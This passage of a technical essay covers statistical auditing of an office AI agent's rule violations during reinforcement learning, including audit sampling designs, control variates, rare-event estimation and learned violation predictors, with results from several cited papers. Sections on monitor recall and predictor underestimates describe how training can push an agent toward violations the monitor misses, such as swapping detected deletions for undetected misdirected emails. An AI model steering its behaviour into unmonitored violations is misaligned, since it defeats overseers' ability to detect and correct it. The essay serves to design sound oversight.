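At 50 per cent recall, auditing all the flagged logs is no better than ignoring the monitor, and it becomes the best split only at 99 per cent recall. Even at 90 per cent recall, the best split gives an estimate with a standard error nearly as large as the true count.

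The company does not know the monitor's recall when it sets the audit probabilities, but in this example a guess that is too low raises the standard error less than one that is too high. If the true recall is 80 per cent and the company plans for 50 per cent, the standard error is 11.9, barely above the lowest possible. If it plans for 99 per cent, the standard error is 14.0.

Reading more flagged logs still finds more violations, which the policy update and any model trained on the labels require as examples. The square-root split finds fewer than 3 of the 10 violations per batch, while reading every flagged log finds 8. A company that wants both a rate and examples has to decide how much precision in the rate to give up for more examples.

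The same square root appears in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an early paper on testing reinforcement-learning agents. The paper estimates how often a simulated car hits a wall and how often a simulated humanoid falls over. The tester can choose the starting situation x, such as the shape of the track, but not the randomness in the agent and the simulator, so even a perfect predictor can give only a probability of failure, f(x). The paper proves that the estimate's variance is lowest when the tester samples situations in proportion to their natural frequency times √f(x).

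Uesato and colleagues draw a situation x from the natural distribution, accept it with probability √f(x), where f is the failure predictor, and run the agent only on accepted situations. They weight each failure by 1/√f(x) and rescale the total using the average of √f over many situations on which they never run the agent. Multiplying f by a constant doesn't change the estimate, so the predictor has to get the relative failure probabilities of situations right, but not the overall failure rate. They also allow exponents other than ½, in case the predictor is systematically too high or too low.

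Training the predictor was hard because the typical fully trained humanoid failed only once in 110,000 episodes, and its training had lasted fewer than 300,000. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. Their method needed 750 runs of the driving agent to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. A company should not expect a monitor of office logs to reduce the number of audits by a factor of 14 to 34, because the simulator labelled every training episode automatically and so gave the predictor far more failures to learn from than 200 audits per update could supply.

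### Score bands and a minimum audit probability

Independent selection makes the number of audits vary from batch to batch. Stratified sampling avoids this. The company sorts episodes into bands, or strata, by monitor score, and the auditors read a fixed number n_h of the N_h episodes in each band h. If they find k_h violations there, the estimated total is

T̂ = Σ (N_h/n_h) k_h.

Jerzy Neyman published the most precise split in 1934. It makes n_h proportional to N_h √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the violation rate in the band. When violations are rare, this is approximately N_h √p_h, which is again the square-root rule. Each band also has its own count and exact confidence interval.

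When violations are rare, stratification alone barely reduces the variance if auditors sample each band in proportion to its size. In the example, they would read 2 flagged logs and 198 others, and the variance would fall by 6 per cent. A larger reduction requires sampling high-scoring bands at a higher rate, or selecting episodes within each band with unequal probabilities.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro take the second course. Their stratified importance sampling gives each band labels in proportion to its size, then favours high-scoring cases within the band and weights the results. They object to Neyman's split because it requires knowing the error rate in each band, which is what the labels are supposed to reveal. They tested the method on six classifiers with error rates from 0.44 to 18.9 per cent, measuring how many times larger the error variance of random sampling was:

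| Data (error rate, labels) | Bands only | Unequal selection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary system (0.44%, 500) | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Proprietary system (0.44%, 2,500) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Handwritten digits, MNIST (0.99%, 100) | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer (2.46%, 50) | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Smaller digit set (3.78%, 80) | not given | 3.4 | 2.2 |

Combining score-based selection with bands usually helps. On the breast-cancer data, the score was a poor guide, and selecting by it alone was worse than random sampling, but adding the bands made up for the loss. On the smaller digit set, forcing the labels to spread across bands in proportion to their size hurt more than it helped. The comparison makes all the weighted designs look somewhat better than they would in practice, because the paper's table shows representative settings picked from a larger grid, while a company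 would have to choose its settings before seeing any labels.

If the office agent's auditors achieved the proprietary system's 6.3-fold gain, the standard error of the count would fall from 22 to 8.8, which is still 88 per cent of the true number.

Every weighted design needs a floor, a minimum audit probability that applies however low the monitor score is. If a violating episode had an audit probability of 1 in 10,000, finding it would add 10,000 to the estimated count, the size of the whole batch. A simple way to set the floor is to spend a share ε of the audits uniformly at random and the rest according to the monitor scores. Then q_i ≥ εn/N for every episode, no weight exceeds N/(εn), and the variance is at most about 1/ε times that of purely random audits. With ε = ½, the variance at most about doubles, so if the monitor missed all 10 violations, the company's standard error would rise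 from 22 to 31.

Uesato and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard, running random testing alongside the weighted method, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Ao and colleagues likewise keep the rate of routine review above zero, whatever the automatic score.

A floor on selection probabilities matters even more for intervals that stay valid when auditors check them after every audit (see the section on acceptance tests). *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds such an interval by accumulating evidence through a kind of betting, and the largest safe bet depends on the smallest selection probability. If one question has a hundredth of its uniform probability, the bets must shrink roughly a hundredfold, and the interval narrows slowly. On some of the paper's synthetic data, uniform sampling beat the more elaborate rules.

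### Correcting the monitor's own estimate

The monitor scores every episode, including those that nobody audits. If r_i is the predicted violation probability, the sum of all r_i is already an estimate of the count, though possibly a very bad one. Audits can correct it:

T̂ = Σ r_i + Σ A_i (V_i − r_i)/q_i.

The first sum covers the whole batch. The second uses the audited episodes to estimate how far the predictions are off in total. Its expected value is Σ (V_i − r_i), so the predictions cancel and the result is correct on average whatever the monitor's quality. Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate. The variance becomes

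Σ (V_i − r_i)² (1/q_i − 1),

so accurate predictions reduce it.

When violations are rare, the control variate often reduces the standard error only slightly. In the example, a flagged episode that is a violation has a predicted probability of only 0.08, so the remaining 0.92 must come from the correction. With 200 random audits, the standard error falls from 22.1 to 21.4. Using the same flags to choose the audits lowered it to 11.5, and adding the control variate to that changes almost nothing. But with a more precise monitor that flagged only 10 episodes, 8 of them violations, the control variate alone would reduce the standard error to 13.3.

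Bad predictions can also increase the standard error. If the monitor assigned a probability of 0.5 to each of the 100 flagged episodes, random audits with this correction would have a standard error of 36, which is larger than without a monitor. The remedy is to multiply the predictions by a coefficient β. The best β depends on how strongly the predictions and the labels vary together, and it is zero if they are unrelated.

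In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) estimate β from earlier audits as they go. Their auditor wants to estimate the misstated fraction of a company's reported money to a stated accuracy and confidence, reading as few transactions as possible. Large transactions matter more, so the auditor draws transactions with probability proportional to their value. If an automatic score is known to be accurate within a fixed percentage, the auditor draws in proportion to the value times the score. If the score's accuracy is unknown, the auditor uses it only as a control variate.

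In 500 simulated trials with an error tolerance of 0.05, uniform sampling alone had to audit every transaction before its interval was narrow enough, while sampling by value finished sooner. The office agent's budget counts every violating episode equally, so there is no value to sample by. A company that cared more about deleted records than misfiled drafts could give each episode a severity weight c_i, and the best audit probability would be proportional to c_i √r_i.

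*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) combines all of these techniques to check labels in a fixed dataset. The method groups records by submitted label and, where useful, by a feature such as the camera that took the picture. After each audit, it updates the predicted error rate e of every group and chooses the next group with probability proportional to its remaining size times √(e(1 − e)), mixed with some uniform sampling. A weighted correction like the one above turns each audit into an unbiased estimate. The table gives the median number of audits, over 100 repetitions, needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5 per cent confidence. The confidence intervals are valid at every stopping time.

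| Data | Lin method, chosen audits | Lin method, random audits | Financial-audit method with control variate | Older method, random audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife records | 603 | 814 | 2,016 | 4,021 |
| Photographs, CIFAR-10N | 790 | 980 | 2,404 | 4,035 |
| Photographs, ReImageNet | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,631 | 2,216 |
| Names in text, CleanCoNLL | 281 | 293 | 233 | 435 |

Most of the improvement over the older method on the Kenyan data came from the predictions and the tighter interval, since random auditing with the same interval needed only 814 audits. Choosing which items to audit reduced the number of audits by another 26 per cent on that data, and by between 4 and 19 per cent on the other datasets. On the CleanCoNLL data, the financial-audit method had the lowest median number of audits, but a quarter of its runs had not reached the target after 5,000.

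Lin and colleagues also tested the version of the financial audit that samples in direct proportion to the predicted error rate. Its median run did not reach the target within 5,000 audits on the Kenyan and CIFAR-10N data, though on ReImageNet it needed only 1,671. This fits the argument for the square root, but the competing methods also build their intervals differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sampling rule.

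These savings are smaller than those of Marsigli and Lopez de Haro. Lin and colleagues explain that choosing audits helps more when uncertainty varies more between groups. The method would suit violations concentrated in a few recognisable kinds of episode. But the precision target is far too loose for the office agent, because a margin of 2 percentage points is 20 times the agent's violation budget.

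### Changing how episodes are generated

Every design described so far chooses among episodes that have already run, so none can estimate the policy's rate more precisely than a complete audit of the batch would. The alternative is to generate episodes in which violations are more frequent and then correct the estimate for that change.

Importance sampling of trajectories does this by running an altered policy π′ instead of π. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. Its weight is the probability of that sequence under π divided by its probability under π′. The environment behaves the same way under both policies, so its probabilities cancel and only the actions remain:

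w = Π π(a_t | s_t) / π′(a_t | s_t).

The estimate is the average of wV over n audited episodes. It is correct on average if π′ can produce every violating trajectory that π can.

The possible gain is much larger than anything from choosing audits. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative standard error into two parts:

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

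Here r is the violation rate under the altered policy, and D measures how much its mix of violations differs from the original policy's. If half the altered episodes contained violations and the mix were unchanged (D = 0), 200 audits would estimate the rate with a relative standard error of 7 per cent. The same number of audits under the original policy would give an error of 224 per cent if its violation rate were exactly at the permitted budget.

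Keeping D small is difficult. Suppose that half of the office agent's violations are improper deletions and half are emails to the wrong people, each at a rate of 0.0005. An altered policy deletes improperly 100 times as often but emails the wrong people a hundredth as often. In 200 episodes, the auditors find about 10 deletions, each with a weight of 0.01, and the estimate comes out near 0.0005. If they audited a thousand such sets of 200 episodes, they would expect to see an email violation in only one. Its weight of 100 would raise that set's estimate by 0.5. The estimate is correct on average over all sets, but nearly every set gives about half the true rate and a small estimated standard error. The true standard error is almost 16 times the true rate.

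*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes a similar case in simulation, where disturbances could make a balancing pendulum fall to the left or to the right. The cross-entropy method, an older adaptive method, learned to push in only one direction. Over 10 trials, its estimates of the failure probability were 54 per cent too low on average, with a spread of only 5 percentage points, so repeating the estimate and checking for agreement would not have exposed the error.

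Their own method learns which disturbances to apply in each state, using a smoothed version of the failure criterion so that near-failures also guide the search. In tests on four simulated systems with failure rates between 2 and 7 in 100,000, each trial used 50,000 runs. The method's average error was 6 to 18 per cent of the true rate, compared with 28 to 81 per cent for ordinary random simulation. They could measure these errors because the simulators needed little enough computing for 10 million reference runs, a check that isn't available to a company whose labels come from people.

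Long episodes create a further problem, often called weight collapse. An episode's weight is the product of its per-step ratios, so small differences accumulate. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios are independent and roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.3. After 50 steps, the logarithm of the weight has a variance of 50 × 0.09 = 4.5. A standard approximation divides the number of samples by e^4.5, or about 90, so 200 episodes are as informative as about 2 equally weighted ones. After 100 steps, the divisor is about 8,100, and a single episode can determine the whole estimate.

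Language models are an extreme case, because every generated token (a word or part of a word) adds a factor to the product. Yang and colleagues build the altered policy by training the model's own weights. The training pushes the model towards the rare event, using a smoother signal that tends to rise with it, and penalises departures from the original model. They adjust the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. They tested more than 300 events on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The events that were easiest to verify were those defined by the presence of particular tokens. For events in this group rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including the compute used to train the altered model.

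These estimates are still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller model, the error for the rarest events was within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) in 95 per cent of repetitions. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to tell whether an agent is at its budget or at twice its budget. Yang and colleagues also hold the prompt fixed, while the office agent's violations depend on a changing stream of tasks. They warn that one cannot tell from the weights in a finite sample whether the altered model has missed another way the event can happen.

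The company could run such a method only in a sandbox, because it is designed to make the agent break the rule. The weights correct for the altered policy, but not for differences between the sandbox and the real computers. Choosing the starting tasks, as Uesato and colleagues did, is less ambitious but more robust, because each episode's weight then contains one ratio instead of one per step. Auditors must still read each log in either case.

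### Why a monitor's recall can fall during training

A monitor is usually tested on violations by past versions of the agent. Training then penalises the violations that auditors find, most of which the monitor flagged. In the example, the auditors find all 8 flagged violations in every batch, but they find one of the 2 missed violations only about once in 50 batches. Counting each of these rare finds 99 times makes the penalty correct on average over many batches. But between those finds, training doesn't penalise the missed kind of violation at all, and if the training code limits the size of each update, much of the correction from a rare find is lost.

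Suppose each round of training halves the flagged violations and leaves the missed ones unchanged. The auditors still read all 100 flagged logs and 100 of the unflagged ones.

| Round | Violations flagged | Violations missed | Recall | Standard error with monitor | Standard error, random audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 14.0 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 14.0 | 17.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 14.0 | 14.0 |
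| 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 14.0 | 12.1 |

The monitor has not changed, and the agent has become safer, with 3 violations per batch instead of 10. But by round 3, the audit design that was clearly better than random audits at the start is worse than them. Its standard error stays at 14 because that error depends only on the violations the monitor misses, while the total number of violations falls. A company that looked only at flagged logs would see an eightfold improvement when the real one was about threefold.

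There is little direct evidence on how quickly this happens. Uesato and colleagues tried searching for failures by rerunning every starting situation in which the agent had failed during training. This was often much faster than random testing, but for one humanoid agent it found nothing, although that agent still failed elsewhere. They explain that an agent can learn to handle the particular cases it was trained on and still fail in others. By contrast, their learned predictor was trained on earlier, weaker agents and still greatly reduced the amount of testing needed for the final ones, so the final agents' failures must have resembled the earlier ones to some extent. However, those agents had not been trained to avoid what the predictor flagged. The risk is greater when a model's predictions become part of the penalty, as they do in the next section.

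Random audits of unflagged logs can reveal a fall in the monitor's recall, but only slowly. With 2 missed violations per batch, the auditors expect to find one about every 50 updates, and by then the policy may have changed completely. The planted violations used to check the auditors' sensitivity can also test the monitor, and would reveal a fall faster. Until the company has such a test, it should set its audit probabilities as if the monitor's recall were lower than last measured.

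## Training a violation predictor on the audited episodes

The estimated violation rate adjusts the multiplier, which sets how many points of reward each violation subtracts. Neither number identifies the actions the policy should avoid, so training also needs examples of violations. The office agent's auditors find only about one violation every five updates. A violation predictor, a model trained on the audited episodes, can make better use of those few examples by estimating violations in unaudited episodes and identifying the steps that caused them.

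### Charging for audited violations directly

The simplest remedy does not use a predictor. When the auditors find a violation in an episode that had audit probability q, the training code subtracts λ/q from that episode's reward. The importance weight 1/q keeps the average penalty for a violation at λ.

With λ = 50 and q = 0.02, the penalty is 2,500 points for 1 in 50 violating episodes and zero for the rest. Its standard deviation is λ√(1/q − 1) = 350 points, seven times its mean.

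The penalty also applies to the whole episode. If one step in a 100-step episode broke the rule, the policy update makes all 100 actions less likely. Over many violating episodes, the effect on the harmful action accumulates, while the effects on the 99 harmless actions cancel because those actions differ between episodes. If every action contributes equally to the size of the update and the harmless actions' contributions point in unrelated directions, m audited violations give a signal of size m and noise of size √(99m). The two are equal at 99 audited violations, which would take the office agent about 500 updates.

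A predictor can do better partly because it can use old labels. Whether a log contains a violation does not depend on which policy produced it, so audits from earlier batches remain valid training examples even though they no longer measure the current policy's rate. After 50 updates at its audit budget, the office agent has 10,000 audited logs, about 10 of which contain violations. This is still very few positive examples, and the predictor must learn which steps caused the violation from a single label per log.

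### Splitting an episode's label across its steps

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, train a predictor on yes/no labels and convert its output into a cost for every step. They assume that a violation cannot be undone, which holds for the flag V because an episode that has broken the rule stays a violating episode. Let g_t be the predicted probability that no violation has occurred by step t. The ratio u_t = g_t/g_(t−1) is the factor by which step t changes that probability, and multiplying the ratios gives the prediction for the whole episode:

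g_T = u_1 · u_2 · … · u_T.

The model keeps every u_t between 0 and 1, so the predicted probability that a violation has occurred never falls as the episode continues. A small recurrent network reads the states and actions in order and updates a summary of the episode so far. A second network computes log u_t from the summaries before and after each step. Training adds up these logarithms to get log g_T and adjusts both networks so that g_T is high for clean episodes and low for violating ones, which requires no labels for individual steps.

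The penalty for step t is −log u_t, where u_t is the factor the predictor assigns to that step. Suppose an office log has four steps, with factors of 0.999 for reading the request, 0.99 for listing the old records, 0.1 for deleting them and 0.98 for writing a summary. The product of the factors, 0.097, is the predicted probability of no violation, so the predicted probability of a violation is about 90 per cent. The penalties are 0.001, 0.01, 2.3 and 0.02 respectively, so the deletion accounts for nearly all of the total.

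The predictor can single out the deletion only by comparing violating episodes with accepted ones. Low and colleagues explain that a step inside a violating episode still gets a factor near 1 if similar steps are common in accepted episodes. The predictor can learn from thousands of clean logs that listing records is harmless, but if it has only one violating log, everything unusual in that log is equally suspect, including the client's name.

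TraCeS was tested on 12 simulated robot tasks. In each, a step could incur a cost of 1, for instance by exceeding a speed limit, and an episode counted as a violation if its total cost exceeded 25. The predictor was given neither the costs nor the limit of 25. The main baseline, which had the same information, learned a cost per step and a limit directly. The average cost of the policies trained with TraCeS was below 25 on all 12 tasks, compared with 5 tasks for the main baseline. An ordinary Lagrangian method that was given the true costs achieved this on only 7 tasks, because its costs hovered around the limit. TraCeS used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled episodes per task, and the main baseline used 6,000 or 12,000.

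These counts understate the supervision the predictor received. In the main experiments, each labelled episode had a yes/no label every 5 or 20 steps, so a 1,000-step episode labelled every 20 steps supplied 50 labels. The predictor had also already trained on an existing dataset, which the counts exclude. Low and colleagues ran a harder test, which corresponds to an audit that records one V per episode, on four tasks with 5,000 labelled episodes. The table compares it with tests that used 1,000 episodes and labels at intervals.

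Average cost, with reward in brackets (the limit on cost is 25):

| Task | True costs known | Baseline, 1,000 episodes | TraCeS, 1,000 episodes | TraCeS, 5,000 episodes, one label each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 14.4 (3,313) | 39.0 (3,074) | 16.3 (2,522) | 16.6 (2,519) |
| HalfCheetah | 2.1 (3,008) | 102.2 (2,567) | 21.3 (2,086) | 50.8 (1,530) |
| AntRun | 25.4 (684) | 34.2 (636) | 23.0 (494) | 26.6 (518) |
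| CarRun | 22.0 (578) | 8.0 (567) | 21.4 (566) | 6.2 (511) |

With one label per episode, the learned policies exceeded the limit on two of the four tasks, despite five times as many labelled episodes. Staying within the limit also reduced reward. With 1,000 episodes, TraCeS earned 2 to 31 per cent less reward than the method given the true costs.

An office auditor who has read a whole log already knows at which step the agent overstepped. The company should have the auditor record that step number for every violation, even if it has no predictor yet. This takes seconds and supplies the labels that the harder test lacked.

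None of these experiments involved rare violations. Low and colleagues asked for at least 90 per cent of episodes to be acceptable, which is a violation budget of 0.1. They also tried 99 per cent on four tasks and kept the average cost under the limit, but that budget of 0.01 is still ten times the office agent's. The violation rate also can't be determined from their results. If half of a policy's episodes have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 48, its average cost of 24 meets the limit even though half of its episodes are violations.

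Low and colleagues replace the budget d with a limit of −log(1 − d) on the average total cost, so that costs add up over steps. The replacement is deliberately cautious, since meeting the new limit implies meeting the old one if the predictor is right, but it becomes extremely cautious at low rates. For d = 0.1 the limit is 0.105, and for d = 0.001 it is about 0.001. With the lower limit, if the predictor gives clean episodes an average violation probability of 0.2 per cent, their cost alone is twice the limit, and the multiplier would keep rising even for an agent that never broke the rule. A true violation that the predictor gives a probability of 99.9 per cent costs −log 0.001 = 6.9 instead of 1, so even if every clean episode got a probability of zero, the limit would permit only about a seventh of the budgeted rate.

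Wrong labels can also raise cost or lower reward. When Low and colleagues flipped 5 per cent of the labels at random, the average cost on the Hopper task rose from 18 to 34, and at 20 per cent it reached 49. On AntRun, the wrong labels mostly reduced reward, which fell from 494 to 310 at the highest noise level. Only 15 per cent of flags from the fallible auditors described earlier are correct, so a predictor trained on unchecked flags would mostly learn the auditors' mistakes. The second reader should therefore check each flag before it enters the training set.

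Low and colleagues also ran a small test in which a person labelled whether a simulated robot fell over. Their method trained on 100 labelled episodes in each of three runs. The robot then completed 20 of 30 test episodes without falling, compared with 15 for the best alternative, a gap that chance could easily explain.

### Giving every step its episode's label

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proposes the other main approach, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), which is cruder and, in one respect, safer. An evaluator labels all or part of an episode as unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. As in TraCeS, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that its steps are safe. Fitting that product directly proved unstable because it shrinks towards zero in long segments. If every step is 99 per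 cent likely to be safe, the product over 1,000 steps is 0.00004. Low and colleagues deal with this by setting a floor on the logarithm of each step's probability. RLSF drops the product and gives every step the label of its segment.

Most of the copied "unsafe" labels are wrong, but they are wrong in a predictable way. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, a truly unsafe step appears only in unsafe segments, so its label is always correct. A safe step appears in both kinds. An ideal classifier trained on these labels gives each step the score

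(appearances in safe segments) / (appearances in all segments),

and RLSF assigns a cost of 1 to any step that scores below one half.

Suppose 10 of the office agent's 10,000 audited logs contain violations, all of them unrequested deletions. If the agent opens the archive in all 10 violating logs and in 40 clean ones, that step scores 0.8 and has a cost of 0. The deletions occur in no clean log, so they score 0 and have a cost of 1. A harmless step that occurs in the 10 violating logs and only 5 clean ones scores 0.33 and also incurs a cost.

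Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough labels for every state and action, the learned cost can be too high but never too low, so a policy that meets the limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true one. The proof assumes that each combination of state and action is either always safe or always unsafe. In the office, that assumption fails if the predictor sees only the screen and the command, because whether deleting records is proper depends on whether the user asked for it. Suppose 95 per cent of deletions were proper and all of those came from clean episodes. Deletion would then score 0.95 and be assigned zero cost, so every improper deletion would pass as safe. The predictor's input must therefore include the user's instruction.

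In seven of the tasks, each labelled episode received a single label, as in an audit. For all of these except Biased Pendulum, the table gives the share of steps that broke the rule. SIM is an earlier method that imitates episodes with high reward and no violation, and SDM is a variant that keeps reward and safety separate. Both received a label for every episode, on the order of 10,000. The columns for known costs show the best run of a Lagrangian method that was given every cost.

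| Task | Episodes labelled for RLSF | RLSF | SDM | SIM | Known costs | RLSF reward as share of known-costs reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 1.9% | 11.4% | 35.2% | 0.4% | 80% |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 0.54% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 0.84% | 65% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 647 | 0.01% | 92.8% | 13.3% | 3.9% | 71% |
| HalfCheetah | 4,113 | 0.06% | 59.4% | 0% | 0.42% | 76% |
| Hopper | 1,925 | 0.29% | 0% | 0% | 0.19% | 83% |
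| Walker2d | 4,170 | 0.05% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.16% | 94% |

Where SIM had no violations, it also scored much lower than RLSF. On HalfCheetah it earned 257 points, against RLSF's 2,113. RLSF makes better use of whole-episode labels than these baselines.

Even with these low percentages, a large share of episodes can contain a violation. Walker2d episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so 0.05 per cent of steps is about one bad step in every two full-length episodes, which means up to half of the episodes could contain a violation. On Point Circle, the average is more than nine bad steps per episode.

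Whole-episode labels worked poorly for Chirra and colleagues when violations were brief and scattered. In tasks where a robot touches small obstacles for a moment, the learned costs were much too high and performance dropped. They switched to labelling every step of about 3,400 to 7,900 episodes per task, each 1,000 steps long. The simulator supplied these millions of labels automatically. These tasks are probably the closest in either paper to the office agent's situation, and they suggest that the auditors should record the step at which a violation occurs.

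RLSF also chooses which episodes to label. It groups similar states and sends an episode to the evaluator if enough of its states belong to groups that have not appeared in any labelled episode. Requests for labels therefore decline as the agent's behaviour becomes familiar. In the paper's comparisons, this led to better policies than choosing episodes at random or by the predictor's uncertainty, with about the same number of labels. TraCeS instead picks the episodes whose predicted total cost is most uncertain relative to its average. With 1,000 labelled episodes, that rule kept the average cost under the limit on all 12 tasks, compared with 10 for random choice.

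Both rules can overlook a rare violation. RLSF's rule counts only states, because including actions made its results worse, so an improper command issued from a familiar screen does not by itself make an episode count as new. TraCeS's rule depends on the predictor's uncertainty, which may be low for a kind of violation missing from its training data. If the chosen episodes contain a larger share of violations than the batch, as flagged logs do, a predictor trained on the raw labels will also give scores that are too high on average. Weighting each labelled episode by 1/q during training corrects this if the company knows q.

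### Asking about actions the agent has not taken

Both methods learn from the label only after the agent breaks the rule. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) describes SABRE, an algorithm meant never to break it. Between episodes, SABRE can request a human label for whether an action would be safe in a state the agent has visited, even if the agent did not take that action.

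SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety rules and discards any that contradict a label. Suppose the candidates all have the form "deleting more than x records at once is out of scope", and the auditor has approved a deletion of 10 records and rejected one of 500. The remaining candidates agree about deletions of up to 10 records and of 500 or more, and disagree about everything in between, which is called the region of disagreement. Until this region shrinks, the agent may delete at most 10 records at a time.

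To shrink it, SABRE repeats three steps:

1. It trains a policy to reach states in which the candidates disagree about some action, using only actions that every candidate considers safe.
2. It runs that policy for a number of episodes and collects the states it visits.
3. It asks for a label on every disputed action in those states and discards the candidates that the answers rule out.

After enough rounds, the algorithm trains a final policy on the real reward, again using only actions that all remaining candidates allow. Bennett and colleagues prove that the agent takes no unsafe action during training, and that with high probability the final policy is close to the best safe one. The number of labels grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

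The guarantee depends on error-free labels. Suppose the true limit is 200 records and an auditor approves a deletion of 400. SABRE then permanently discards every candidate with a limit below 400, including the true one, and the agent may delete up to 400 records at a time. If auditors miss 10 per cent of violations, the chance of at least one such error in ten questions about unsafe actions is 65 per cent.

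The true rule must also be among the candidates. A simple limit on deletions is easy to list, but "outside the authorised scope" is not, and a set of candidates broad enough to contain it would give conflicting labels to almost every new log, leaving the agent with hardly any permitted actions. For such cases SABRE requires a known policy that is always safe. An office agent might be able to use handing the task back to an employee as that policy. But if the agent is halfway through moving records and stopping would leave them in two places, handing over may itself be a violation, and SABRE would then lack the safe policy its guarantee requires.

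A company can use SABRE's questions without relying on its guarantee. An auditor reading a log can also judge a few commands that the agent considered or might plausibly have issued. This gives the predictor examples of violations that never happened, and the number of these examples doesn't depend on the agent's violation rate. These answers cannot count toward the rate estimate, because the agent never issued the commands.

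### How training seeks out the predictor's underestimates

Chirra and colleagues' proof that learned costs are never too low applies to an ideal predictor with enough labels. A real predictor overestimates some costs and underestimates others, and policy training then favors actions with high reward and low predicted cost. The errors do not average zero over the actions selected this way, even if they do over all actions.

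Suppose the office agent has ten equally rewarding ways to finish a task, each with a true violation probability of 0.001. The predictor's estimates are correct on average, with independent normal errors whose standard deviation is 0.0005. The policy learns to use the way with the lowest estimate. The lowest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the estimate for the chosen way averages 0.00023, less than a quarter of the true probability. With 100 ways, the lowest estimate would be negative on average.

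Reward can make missed violations more common. For example, suppose a policy earns more reward for finishing sooner, and deleting old records is faster than archiving them one by one. If the predictor doesn't flag the deletions as violations, training can push the policy toward deleting records.

The problem also affects methods that see every cost, because many of them rely on a critic, a network that predicts the remaining cost of an episode from its current state. Critics usually train partly on their own predictions for later states, so an underestimate can spread backwards to earlier steps. Several methods counter this by raising the predictions on purpose:

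- CAL trains several critics and charges the policy an upper value, their average plus a multiple of the spread between them.
- MICE keeps a memory of states that proved costly and adds an extra cost when the agent comes near one.
- Conservative safety critics train the critic to overestimate the probability of failure, and the agent rejects actions whose estimate is too high.

The same ideas work for a violation predictor, but only for violations that the auditors have already found. Suppose the company trains five predictors, each on a random resample of the audited logs, and only one of those logs contains an improper deletion. Each resample has a 37 per cent chance of leaving that log out, so the predictors will tend to disagree about deletions and the upper value will rise, as it should. If no audited log contains an email to the wrong person, no resample does either. All five predictors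 may then agree that such emails are harmless, and the spread between them adds no protection. A memory of costly states also misses violations that the auditors have not found.

Raising the predictions also lowers reward, because it penalises every harmless action that resembles a violation or is merely unfamiliar. Chirra and colleagues saw this effect on Car Circle, where RLSF overestimated costs and earned 65 per cent of the reward available with known costs. Allowing extra cost to offset the bias raised the reward. The safety guarantee holds only if the allowance is no larger than the bias, which nobody knows in advance.

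Overestimates also tend to last longer than underestimates. Chirra and colleagues point out that an agent avoids actions whose risk the predictor overestimates, so it never collects the labels that would correct the error, whereas it is drawn to actions whose risk is underestimated, and the new labels reveal the mistake. In their experiments, a predictor that kept only recent labels made the policy too cautious, which fits this account.

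But with few audits, the second correction is slow. If the agent starts committing an overlooked kind of violation in 1 per cent of its episodes, 200 random audits find at least one case in 87 per cent of updates. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, which is enough to use up the entire budget, finding the first case takes between five and six updates on average, and that one example may not change the predictor much. So the company can expect large underestimates to correct themselves, but not those about the size of its budget.

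### Separate audits for the predictor and the rate

TraCeS uses its predicted costs both to update the policy and to adjust the multiplier, so when violations are rare, one prediction error can distort both. Suppose the policy replaces improper deletions, which the predictor detects, with misdirected emails, which it does not. The predicted violation rate falls towards zero, and the multiplier falls with it. The agent then receives no penalty for the emails and a smaller penalty than before for any remaining deletions, although its true violation rate has not changed.

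The company should therefore use the predictor to distribute the penalty over steps and episodes, and use audits to set the multiplier. The audits used to estimate the rate must cover episodes that the predictor has not trained on. Otherwise the previous section's correction, which adjusts the predicted total by the errors on the audited episodes, fails. A predictor that has memorised the labels makes no errors on those episodes, so the adjustment is zero. If it has memorised 200 clean logs and gives every other log a violation probability of 0.0001, the estimate is about 1 violation in the batch, with no apparent error, even if the true number is 10.

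Keeping estimation and training separate need not reduce the number of audits available for either. The auditors draw 200 random logs from the new batch and first use them to estimate the violation rate, taking any predictions from a model trained only on earlier batches. They then add these logs to the training set for the next version of the predictor. If the company also wants to label novel or uncertain episodes, those audits must come out of the same 200. Reserving 50 for this leaves 150 random audits and raises the standard error of the raw rate from 2.2 to 2.6 times the budget.

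Measuring the predictor's recall also requires violations that were left out of its training data. If the company holds back three confirmed violations and the predictor catches all of them, its true recall could still be as low as 37 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Planted violations can enlarge this test set, but they cover only the kinds that someone thought to plant, so the random audits have to continue however well the predictor scores.

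## How many audits an update of the multiplier needs

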